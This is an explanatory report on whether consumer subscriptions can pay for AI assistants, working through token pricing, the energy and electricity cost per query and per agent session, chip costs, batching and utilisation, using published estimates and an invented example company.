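# Can consumer subscriptions pay for AI assistants, or does the business depend on replacing paid work?

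## What does an AI assistant company sell, and what does it have to pay for?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini. Most people who use them pay nothing, but every answer costs the company money. Some people who follow the industry expect monthly subscriptions from ordinary users to cover this cost eventually. Others think the only large enough source of money is the wages employers now pay for work the software might do instead.

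### Why every reply costs something

An assistant runs on a language model, which is a very large collection of numbers. During training, a company's computers adjust these numbers until the model is good at continuing text. Training occupies thousands of specialised chips, and the company pays for it before any customer uses the model. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

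A model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. It writes a reply one token at a time. For each token, chips run the conversation so far, including the reply's earlier tokens, through the model's numbers, so a 300-word reply takes about 400 rounds of calculation. By contrast, someone writes a web page once and stores it on a server, and each further reader costs the owner almost nothing. An assistant company cannot reuse its answers in the same way, because the next user will ask something else.

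The full cost of inference, including chips, other hardware, electricity, building and network, is the serving cost. It depends on what people ask for as well as on how many of them ask. The rate card that OpenAI publishes for large business customers sets out how the company turns tokens into a bill:

charge = (input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

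Input is what the model reads, and output is what it writes. Cached input is text the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. The company stores it in a reusable form and charges much less for it. Asking a model to reason harder doesn't change the price per token, but it can increase the number of tokens because the model writes out more reasoning before it answers.

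### What is on sale

OpenAI sells nearly every kind of product in this market, so its prices are a convenient example. The subscription prices below come from OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and *ChatGPT Business overview*, and the token prices from its *Flagship models*, all as they stood between late October and early December 2026. The price of Go, the cheapest paid plan, comes from IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Plans 2026*, which took it from OpenAI's pricing page in October.

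| Product | US list price | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Everyday text chat without a set limit, capped use of other tools, ads in some countries |
| Go | $8 a month | Higher caps on images, files and data analysis; OpenAI is testing ads in some regions |
| Plus | $20 a month | More models, reasoning and tools, and an agent |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 a month | Much larger allowances, faster modes on the upper two plans |
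| Business, Standard seat | $25 a month, or $20 on annual billing | A shared workspace for a firm's staff |
| Business, Premium seat | $125 a month, or $100 on annual billing | The same with higher limits |
| API, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens | Model output for the customer's own software |
| API, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens | The same from OpenAI's top model |

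The API is the interface through which businesses and developers buy model output, usually by the token. It is the only product in the table whose price directly follows use. If a user sends GPT-6.2 Sol a question that is 1,000 tokens long with its context and gets a 500-token reply, the input costs 0.2 cents and the reply 0.5 cents at list prices, for a total of 0.7 cents.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, and this can make it far more expensive than a chat. To book an evening class, an agent has to search, open several pages, compare times, fill in a form and check that the booking went through. At each step the model processes much of the earlier text again. If the booking takes 200,000 tokens of new input, 2 million of cached input (10 cents per million on this model) and 50,000 of output, it comes to $1.10, excluding fees for searches and for storing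 text in the cache. These token counts are invented, but a task like this can easily cost a hundred or more times as much as a chat. At these rates, the $20 that a Plus subscriber pays would buy about 2,850 of the chats or 18 of the bookings. These figures are based on prices, and OpenAI's own costs may be well above or below them.

OpenAI also charges more for speed. The fastest mode of its GPT-6.2 models costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027, while background requests that can wait up to eight hours get a 40% discount. The discount makes sense if some chips would otherwise be idle. A chip costs its owner about the same whether or not it is busy, so the cost of each reply depends on utilisation, the share of the chip's available capacity used to serve users.

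OpenAI's consumer agents, called Dots, browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, and each has its own cloud computer (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). OpenAI first offered them only to people paying at least $100 a month. On December 2, 2026, it extended them to the $20 plan, a change it attributed to models that use fewer tokens per task (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

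A subscription brings in a fixed sum each month while the subscriber's use can vary enormously, so the company has to cap some use. OpenAI counted messages until recently. Starting in December 2026, it counts tokens in a single allowance that covers both ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the new allowances when Keverenge (2026) covered the change in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*. "Instant" chat, the quick reply without long reasoning, does not count against the allowance. Free users also have unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. OpenAI probably wouldn't leave simple chat uncapped if a typical user could run up a large bill with it. The expensive users more likely run agents, long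 reasoning, or image and voice tools.

The more expensive plans do not close the gap between price and use, and may widen it. When OpenAI introduced its $500 plan in September, IntuitionLabs put the plan's allowance at 25 times that of Plus, for 25 times the price. In November OpenAI doubled the $500 plan's allowance for Codex and for Work, its agent for office tasks, but did not change the allowance for Plus. If both figures refer to the same allowance, the $500 plan now offers about 50 times as much use as Plus for 25 times the price.

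### Where the money goes

Serving cost rises with use, but the cost of training and research doesn't depend on how many people use the model. It includes the chips that train the next model and the many experiments that come before it. The company has to keep spending on both because customers can move to a rival with a better model. It also pays for salaries, marketing, offices and lawyers, as any firm does.

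Compute commitments are contracts to buy computing capacity in future years, often payable whether or not the company uses it. They largely cover the same serving and training costs, so adding them to those costs would count much of the spending twice. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public, lists purchase agreements of $895.4 billion, and Forlini quotes the filing's statement that "substantially all" of this is for compute and infrastructure. The filing also lists failure to secure even more computing power as a major risk. A company that commits in advance risks turning customers away if it buys too little capacity and paying for idle chips if it buys too much.

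Harrier, a small invented company with a million users, illustrates the accounting terms. Its paying share, the fraction of users with a paid plan, is 5%. Those 50,000 people each pay $20 a month, so monthly revenue is $1 million. Serving all million users costs $600,000 a month. Training and research cost another $500,000, nearly all of it for computing, and staff, marketing and everything else cost $200,000.

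Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service. Harrier's is 40%, because it spends $600,000 on delivery and earns $1 million. That figure depends on how Harrier records the cost of serving free users. If serving paying users takes $250,000 of the $600,000, and Harrier books the rest as marketing, it can report a gross margin of 75% even though its total spending hasn't changed. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all running costs. Harrier spends $1.3 million in total, so its operating margin is minus 30% however it records the cost of free users.

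Annualised revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a year. If Harrier's monthly revenue grew steadily from $100,000 in January to $1 million in December, it could announce a run rate of $12 million after earning $6.6 million over the year. The two figures can differ by a factor of two in a fast-growing business, so comparing one company's run rate with another's annual revenue is misleading.

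### Three tests of whether revenue can sustain the business

People who say that subscriptions can or cannot "sustain" AI assistants often have different bills in mind. Three tests separate them:

- Test 1: revenue covers serving cost, for free users as well as paying ones.
- Test 2: revenue also covers training, research, staff, marketing and all other running costs.
- Test 3: revenue also earns a return on the capital committed. Investors get back what they put in, with at least what the money could have earned elsewhere at similar risk.

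Harrier passes test 1 by $400,000 a month and fails test 2 by $300,000 a month. If its training and staff bills stayed the same, it would break even with 75% more users in the same mix of free and paid. A company that fails test 1 cannot break even by adding users, because they increase its losses until it raises prices, cuts costs or limits use.

SpaceX, which sells a personal agent named Grok Bot, may have met this problem in 2026. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the agent had reached 800,000 paid weekly users by early November, when Elon Musk described its costs as "unsustainably high" relative to revenue. That phrase does not quite mean that serving cost exceeded revenue, but it does show that charging every user does not guarantee that an agent will pass test 1 comfortably.

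Test 3 is much harder. Suppose investors have put $20 million into Harrier and want it back over five years with a 10% annual return. Harrier then needs about $5.3 million a year left over after all running costs. On revenue of $12 million, that means an operating margin of 44%, and Harrier's is minus 30%. Suppose also that it has contracted to buy $26 million of computing next year, while it now uses about $13 million a year. Unless use and revenue roughly double, the contract will also worsen its results on the first two tests. Whether Harrier can pass test 3 therefore depends largely on its growth, which can't be determined from this year's accounts.

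The tests are also harder to apply to consumer revenue alone, because the same model may serve a student on the free plan and a bank that buys tokens through the API, and there is no single correct way to divide the training bill between them. Consumer revenue may fail test 2 if it has to cover the whole bill, but may pass if it has to cover only the extra cost of a consumer product. Test 1 is mostly unaffected, since a company can count the tokens each group uses.

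### Subscriptions, paid work and what lies between

Labour substitution is the use of AI to do work that a buyer would otherwise have paid a person to do, so that the buyer pays for fewer hours. Augmentation is the use of AI to make workers more productive without reducing the paid hours. For example, an accounting firm might buy a Business seat for each of its ten bookkeepers and find that the monthly accounts take half the time. If the firm keeps all ten and takes on more clients, that is augmentation. If it dismisses two, leaves a post empty when someone retires, or stops hiring temporary staff in the busy season, that is substitution. OpenAI bills the firm the same amount in every case, so a rise in business revenue does not by itself show that AI is replacing anyone.

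An AI assistant company could earn a good deal of revenue from sources other than consumer subscriptions and labour substitution. Businesses may pay a lot for software that replaces nobody, as when an accounting firm buys it and keeps all ten of its bookkeepers. They may also pay for work that no one would have done before, such as translating every internal memo. Advertising earns money from people who will never subscribe. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* that it planned to test ads on the Free and Go plans in the US, and promised to keep its more expensive plans ad-free.

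Consumer subscriptions and the replacement of paid work also overlap as sources of revenue. Someone who drafts a will with a $20 plan instead of paying a solicitor has replaced paid work through a consumer subscription. A programmer may pay for Plus privately and use it all day at the office. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promotes the agent on the Plus plan for use both at home and at work, and its examples from "everyday life" include building a website and a launch video for a side business, jobs that might otherwise have gone to a paid designer. It is also hard to infer a subscription's purpose from its price, because a Standard business seat on annual billing costs the same as Plus. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, pointed out that OpenAI's count of more than 100 million paying subscribers combines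 individuals with business seats, and that the company has not said how many of each there are.

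## How much energy does a query use, and what does the electricity cost?

Electricity gets more public attention than any other part of serving cost. If each answer used enough of it, subscriptions could fail test 1 (whether revenue covers the cost of serving all users) even without counting the cost of chips. The usual unit for one query is the watt-hour (Wh), the energy a 10-watt light bulb uses in six minutes. Utilities bill in kilowatt-hours (kWh), each equal to 1,000 Wh.

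### An ordinary chat reply

Google has published the most detailed figure for a commercial assistant. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, based on the metered energy of the machines that run Gemini divided by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory of their host computers used 0.06 Wh, idle reserve machines used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion together used another 0.02 Wh. The total excludes training, the internet connection and the user's device.

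The same researchers got 0.10 Wh when they counted only the energy used by the chips in Google's most efficient data centres. The larger figure is more relevant to a company's electricity bill, which also covers idle machines and cooling.

Two months earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on his blog that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain how the figure was calculated, which models it covers, or whether it includes idle machines. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the number but thought it left out a lot. OpenAI does not seem to have added much since. Its page *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), last updated in June 2026, cites an outside estimate, and the company acknowledges there that it has not published energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4.

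The outside estimate is about 0.3 Wh, and it comes from the research group Epoch AI. In February 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* worked it out from the hardware:

- Writing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's numbers that is active. Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active numbers for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's leading general model, so a 500-token reply takes about 100 trillion operations.
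- Nvidia's H100 chip can perform almost 1,000 trillion operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI assumed that it reaches a tenth of this in practice, so the reply takes about one second of one chip's time.
- A chip draws up to 1,500 watts once its share of the server and the building is included, and Epoch AI assumed that it averages 70% of that. One second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 Wh.

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o, and Epoch AI found that other plausible assumptions gave about 0.1 to 4 Wh per query. The often-repeated 3 Wh figure is a 2023 estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries, based on older chips running at full power and replies of 2,000 tokens, far longer than most chat replies.

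Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, took a similar approach but used measured speeds for large open models, whose size is public. They estimated the energy of a query like this:

energy = overhead factor × machine's power × tokens in the reply ÷ tokens the machine writes per second

A machine with eight H100s draws about 7.1 kilowatts in heavy use. If it generates 2,300 tokens a second across all its conversations, and cooling and power conversion add a fifth to the power, a 300-token reply uses 0.31 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues got the same median when they simulated 10,000 combinations of reply length, power and overhead, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The speed depends on batching, which means processing many users' conversations together. Studies that ran one conversation at a time overestimated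 the energy by a factor of 4 to 20, according to the same researchers.

The researchers on that study all work for Microsoft, and those on the Google study for Google, so both groups had some interest in a low number. However, the independent estimates are similar. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates and adjusts them to count the same equipment. The five that describe a default chat model, or a typical large model in commercial use, range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. Only Google's is a measurement with a published method, but a short chat reply is unlikely to use ten times as much.

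These figures are more than a year old, and both the models and how people use them have changed. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because the models became more efficient. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimated the energy for a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 Wh in July 2026, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

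### Why a median says little about heavy users

Long reasoning uses much more energy. Oviedo and colleagues simulated replies with a median length of 5,000 tokens and found a median use of 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much as for ordinary replies. This may be too low, because they assumed that a machine's speed stops falling once a reply passes a certain length. *TokWatt* gives a reference value of 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, with a range from 1.1 to 34 Wh. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) starts from an estimate near the top of that range, 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 query with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. Long inputs also increase energy use. Epoch AI estimated that reading a 100,000-token document would take almost 40 Wh, though only once per conversation rather than with every message.

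The median energy per query can stay the same however much energy the longest queries use. Suppose 90 of 100 queries use 0.24 Wh each and the other ten use 4 Wh each. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the average is 0.62 Wh, and those ten queries use 65% of the energy. If they used 40 Wh each, the median would still be 0.24 Wh.

Google's median is based on averages for each model rather than measurements of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. A very long conversation on that model is averaged with its other prompts, and a model that uses more energy per prompt but handles few prompts barely affects the median. The researchers chose the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate share of the energy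 and they wanted to describe a typical one. That is reasonable for telling users about their own footprint, but a company has to pay for the energy used by all prompts.

Oviedo and colleagues roughly estimate that a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each. This is more than twice their median of 0.31 Wh, partly because a small number of long replies raise the average and partly because the estimate includes an allowance for spare machines, networking and uneven demand over the day. If one query in ten involves long reasoning, the average rises to 1.7 Wh, and those long queries use about 60% of the total energy.

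### Agents and coding sessions

No provider has published energy measurements for agents. The available figures come mostly from programmers who counted the tokens in their own logs and multiplied the count by an estimated energy per token.

*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimated the electricity used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median session made 24 requests to the model, processed about 592,000 tokens and used an estimated 41 Wh. Couch often runs two or three sessions at once, and a median day came to 1,300 Wh, as much as several thousand chat replies. *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Hausfather, 2026), published in The Climate Brink, described heavier use. Over eight weeks, 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. Hausfather's central estimate for the total was 170 kWh, with a plausible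 range of about 70 to 330 kWh. The central estimate works out to about 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh a day.

About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were cached input, the earlier text that an agent reuses at every step, and only about 0.4% were output. Although the cached text is stored, the model still has to read it to generate each new token. Nobody outside the companies knows how much energy that takes, and estimates of agents' energy use depend heavily on it.

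*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an energy estimate depends on whether it counts cached text. The researchers recorded ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, almost a billion tokens, 95% of them cached. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator that counts only output tokens, estimated that this work used about 10 kWh. The researchers' own model, which includes the energy used to read cached text, estimated about 250 kWh. They had tested their model only on short requests without a cache, and they considered its results to be at or near the high end of the plausible range.

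The three programmers did different amounts of work, so energy per million tokens makes for a better comparison:

| Source of the estimate | Wh per million tokens, mostly cached |
|---|---|
| EcoLogits, applied by Vartziotis and colleagues | 10 |
| Hausfather, central estimate | 53 |
| Couch, median session | 69 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, own model | 250 |

The two middle figures are not fully independent, because Hausfather used Couch's factors in one of his three methods. The range is 25-fold, compared with less than twofold for the best estimates of a chat reply. Differences between AI models may explain some of it, but the estimates from EcoLogits and from the model by Vartziotis and colleagues differ by that much for the same work.

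Teams of agents can use far more energy than one programmer. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a software project in which a main agent and 166 sub-agents read 4.73 billion tokens in 15 days. Even if all those tokens came from the cache, the reading alone would use 184 kWh by Couch's factors, about as much electricity as an average US household uses in six days.

### From watt-hours to dollars

US commercial customers, the class in which the Energy Information Administration (EIA) usually counts data centres, paid an average of 14.37 cents per kWh in February 2026, according to YCharts' *US Electric Utility Commercial Retail Price* (2026). YCharts' *US Average Retail Price of Electricity in the Industrial Sector* puts the industrial price at about 8.5 cents. The EIA estimates these prices by dividing utilities' revenue by the amount of electricity they sell, according to its *Electricity Monthly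 Update* (2026). A large data centre with its own supply contract may pay closer to the industrial price, so the table below uses both.

| Use in one month | Energy | Cost at 8.53 cents | Cost at 14.37 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary chats at 0.24 Wh | 0.216 kWh | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| 900 long reasoning replies at 4 Wh | 3.6 kWh | 31 cents | 52 cents |
| One agent task a day at 150 Wh | 4.5 kWh | 38 cents | 65 cents |
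| Couch's coding, 22 median days | 28.6 kWh | $2.44 | $4.11 |
| Hausfather's agent use, 30 average days | 90 kWh | $7.68 | $12.93 |

Someone who pays $20 a month and sends 30 ordinary messages a day costs the company about 3 cents a month in electricity. Free users add to this, but the total is still small compared with the subscription price. Epoch AI cited a figure of 1 billion ChatGPT messages a day from 300 million users, or about 100 a month each. If one query in ten is long, the average query uses 1.7 Wh, and each user's electricity costs 2.4 cents a month at the commercial price. If 5% of users pay, as at the invented company Harrier, each subscription has to cover 20 people, whose electricity costs 49 cents a month in total.

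The price of electricity would have to rise enormously to threaten that business. The average US price in February 2026 was 9% higher than a year earlier, and Virginia's was 26% higher, according to Facilities Dive (2026). But even if the commercial price doubled, the 20 people's electricity would cost less than a dollar a month.

For heavy agent use like Hausfather's, the central estimate of the electricity cost is about $13 of a $20 subscription. At the rate Vartziotis and colleagues estimated, it would be about $62. A company could not offer that much use for $20, but other costs would become a problem before electricity did. At the API prices of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, a month of Hausfather's tokens would cost about $360. The central estimate of the electricity cost is less than 4% of this, and the highest is 17%. List prices include a margin of unknown size, so these percentages are not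 shares of serving cost, but they suggest that most of the cost of serving a heavy user is not electricity. Ostrovsky likewise described energy costs as small relative to hardware costs.

Couch's figures appear to give an even lower share of roughly 1%, or about 19 cents of electricity for $15 to $20 worth of tokens. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Couch took the energy of a long query from Epoch AI and then assumed that each kind of token uses energy in proportion to Anthropic's price for it. Under that assumption, every dollar of tokens uses about the same energy, whatever the agent does. Couch checked the result by scaling it up to Anthropic's revenue at the time, which implied about 85 megawatts for inference. Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's estimate, thought the true figure was above 80 megawatts, so the 1% is probably not far off, though it could be somewhat low.

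### When power is cheap but scarce

A company may easily afford electricity and still not get enough of it. The chips need a data centre with a power supply, and arranging a new grid connection can take longer than installing the chips. Until it has that connection, the company cannot serve more queries at that site at any ordinary price.

Demand is growing quickly. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kWh) in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November the agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The limits on growth it named included delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging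 and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The research firm Gartner expects faster growth, to more than 1,200 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Bahi.

American utilities had little practice in expanding this fast. According to EIA (2026), US electricity demand grew by 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019 and by about 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025, with data centres driving the increase. Many AI companies have responded by generating their own power on site, usually from natural gas. Ostrovsky reported that xAI, which makes the Grok models, brought a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days this way. Data centres could also use less power when the grid is busiest. Ostrovsky cited an estimate that cutting their annual energy use by 0.25% at those times would free up 76 gigawatts of US grid capacity,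 but noted that the technical problems are considerable.

Ordinary chat contributes very little to the shortage. Oviedo and colleagues cited a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day in July 2025. At their average of 1.7 Wh per query, those queries would draw about 0.18 gigawatts continuously, or 0.3% of what the world's data centres used that year. Agents could contribute much more. Bahi calculated that if a billion people each had 20 short chats and delegated ten tasks to an agent every day, this use would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as Gartner expects all data centres to average in 2026. The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes 150 Wh per agent task, which is uncertain.

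A data centre with 100 megawatts available for inference can answer 10 billion chats a day at 0.24 Wh each, or carry out 16 million agent tasks at 150 Wh. A company that is short of power has to decide which customers get it, so revenue per kilowatt-hour matters. The $20 subscriber who sends 900 ordinary chats a month brings in about $93 per kWh. By Couch's estimate, API customers bring in about $13 per kWh at list prices, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. A subscriber with Hausfather's habits would bring in about $2.20 per kWh even on a $200 plan. All of these are far above the electricity cost of 14 cents per kWh, so a company with customers waiting could pay several times the normal price to get power sooner. When it cannot get more, it has good reason to keep selling simple chat and to ration agents on flat-rate plans.

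## What does it cost to serve a query once the chips are counted?

Electricity is a small part of serving cost because the chips are so expensive. IntuitionLabs collected estimates of $30,000 to $50,000 for an Nvidia B200 chip, and $3 million to $6.5 million for a rack of 72 of the newer GB300s. A company has to earn that money back within a few years, so the cost of a reply depends mostly on how much chip time it uses. That depends on how many other people the chips are serving at the same time.

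### How one machine answers many people at once

A model starts by reading the whole prompt, including any earlier conversation. All of this text is available at once, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel, and their arithmetic speed limits how quickly they finish. The model produces intermediate results for every token, and the machine keeps them in memory so that it doesn't have to compute them again. These saved results are the conversation's stored context. Cached input is stored context that a later request reuses.

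To write each token of the reply, the chips must then move the model's numbers from memory to the processors. When they serve only one conversation, this takes far longer than the arithmetic, so the limit at this stage is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a short conversation with a model that runs on one chip:

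time per token = the longer of (model size ÷ memory bandwidth) and (arithmetic per token × conversations ÷ arithmetic speed)

An Nvidia H100 that rents for $2 an hour reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it needs 21 milliseconds to read a model made of 70 billion one-byte numbers. The arithmetic for one conversation takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the processors are idle more than 99% of the time. A single reading can serve every conversation in a batch, so the company can add users at almost no extra cost until the batch reaches about 300 conversations, when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

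| Conversations in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | $11.78 |
| 10 | 47 | 470 | $1.18 |
| 100 | 47 | 4,700 | $0.12 |
| 300 | 47 | 14,100 | $0.04 |
| 600 | 24 | 14,300 | $0.04 |

Real machines do worse than this. Erdil's full model adds the stored context, delays in communication between chips, and more realistic speeds. For Llama 3 70B, Meta's open model of this size, the resulting cost is 27 cents per million tokens, with seven chips serving 136 conversations at once, each at 107 tokens per second.

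Replies also start to slow down well before the batch reaches the size in the simple formula. For each new token, the chips can read the model once for the whole batch, but they have to read each conversation's stored context separately. In Erdil's example, the model Mistral Large 2 takes up 244 gigabytes, and the stored context of a 100,000-token conversation takes up 36. With more than about seven such conversations, the chips spend more time reading context than reading the model. At $2 per chip-hour, reading the context alone costs about $6 per million output tokens, and a larger batch does not reduce that cost. Some newer models compress the context. DeepSeek-V3's takes up about a sixth as much memory per token.

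Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters. The rack's output stops growing at about 870 simultaneous users when prompts are 8,000 tokens long, and at about 130 when they are 25,000 tokens long.

Companies can use some of the idle time. While the chips wait for memory during one group's replies, they can do the arithmetic for the next group's prompts. A small draft model can also guess several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that drafting raises a rack's total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

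A company still has to choose between cheap replies and fast ones. *InferenceX Articles*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a public benchmark of AI chips, explains that processing queries in larger batches makes each reply cheaper but slower. In one configuration that the firm measured, speeding up each reply from about 25 to 260 tokens per second reduced each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Users got replies about ten times faster, but each token cost roughly 30 times as much.

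These mechanics also explain why output tokens cost more than input tokens. Erdil estimates that chips do a third to a fifth as much work when writing replies in short conversations as when reading prompts. OpenAI charges five times as much for output as for input on GPT-6.2 Sol.

### From chip-hours to cents per query

The cost of a token follows from the hourly cost of the hardware and the number of tokens it processes:

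cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation) × 1,000,000

A chip costs more per hour to rent than to own. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a GB300 at $2.31 an hour for a very large cloud company, based on July 2026 prices. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median posted rental price for the newest generation of chips at $5.45 an hour in November 2026. That is an on-demand price, and an AI company with a long contract would probably pay less. The rental price also matters to a company that owns its chips, because it can't rent out a chip while using it to serve free users.

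The makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not disclose the size of their models, so the number of tokens here comes from an open model. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports 6,182 tokens per second for each GB300 chip running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Prompts were 8,000 tokens long, replies were 1,000 tokens, and each user received 27 tokens per second. The calculation below assumes that the speed per chip counts input and output tokens together, as SemiAnalysis's costs per token do for this kind of test.

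At full load, the chip would process 22.3 million tokens an hour. At 50% utilisation and the rental price of $5.45 an hour, a million tokens cost an average of 49 cents. Most of those tokens are input. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, that average means 34 cents per million for input and $1.70 per million for output.

Agents need a separate calculation because most of what they process is cached. SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark replays real coding sessions. The firm's *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports that each B300 chip processes 71,955 tokens per second on this benchmark when every user gets 50 tokens per second. At the same rental price and utilisation, this comes to 4.2 cents per million tokens. The average prompt in Hausfather's coding log can serve as the agent task. It led to about 2.8 million tokens of mostly cached text.

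| Request | Tokens | Cost on rented chips | Cost on owned chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 1,000 in, 500 out | 0.12 cents | 0.05 cents |
| Long reasoning answer | 1,000 in, 5,000 out | 0.88 cents | 0.37 cents |
| Agent task | 2.8 million, mostly cached | 12 cents | 5 cents |

An agent task costs about as much as 100 short chats, even though each of its tokens is far cheaper. These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. Epoch AI's model of the GB200 rack implies that each chip would produce about eight times as many tokens with the smaller Kimi K2.6, which would reduce the cost of a chat on rented chips to less than 0.02 cents. But IntuitionLabs found on-demand prices of up to $14.24 an hour at the largest cloud companies in September 2026, which would raise it to 0.31 cents.

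The cost of the agent task also depends heavily on speed. At 75 tokens per second for each user, the same B300 chip processed only 11,247 tokens per second in total, which would raise the cost to 76 cents. The best result at that speed came from different serving software, which may explain part of the increase. In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI found that leading models wrote between 30 and 60 tokens per second, so 50 is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary service.

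Electricity accounts for 3% to 12% of the hourly cost of a chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB200 NVL72* (2026) lists output both per chip and per megawatt, which implies that a B300 draws about 1.9 kilowatts. Running one for an hour therefore takes 16 cents of electricity at the industrial price or 27 cents at the commercial price. This is 3% to 5% of the rental price, or 7% to 12% of the $2.26 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates for owning the chip. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) also found that electricity had little effect when it compared a system of cheaper pooled chips with an ordinary GPU server. The cheaper system's advantage in tokens per dollar came mainly from its purchase price, so it shrank only slightly when the system was assumed to draw up to three times its measured power.

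The same data provide a check on estimates of agents' energy use, which is uncertain. A B300 that draws 1.9 kilowatts and processes 71,955 tokens per second uses about 7 watt-hours per million tokens. At half load, it would use at most about 15. Both figures are much closer to 10 watt-hours, the lowest of the earlier estimates, than to the 53 and 69 watt-hours estimated by Hausfather and Couch. Either the higher estimates are too high for the newest chips, or Claude needs several times as much computing per token as DeepSeek's model.

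### Idle chips and ageing chips

The 50% utilisation in the examples is an assumption, because AI companies do not publish the real figure. Outside estimates often ignore utilisation. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% of them take only the model and the number of tokens as inputs. It also describes one cost model that assumes full utilisation during working hours and another that assumes 80%.

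A consumer service can't easily keep its chips that busy, because people ask more questions during the day than at night. If the company buys enough chips for the busiest hour, many will be idle at other times. It can use the idle chips for work that can wait, such as discounted background requests. It can also limit use at busy times, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced quotas during peak hours.

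Low traffic also means smaller batches on the chips that are running. In SemiAnalysis's comparison of the B200 and GB300, the GB300 system cost 0.8 cents per million tokens when it served about 993 agent conversations at once, at 72 tokens per second each. It cost 9.8 cents when it served about five, at 109 tokens per second. A small company with few users can therefore pay much more per token than OpenAI or Google for the same model on the same hardware.

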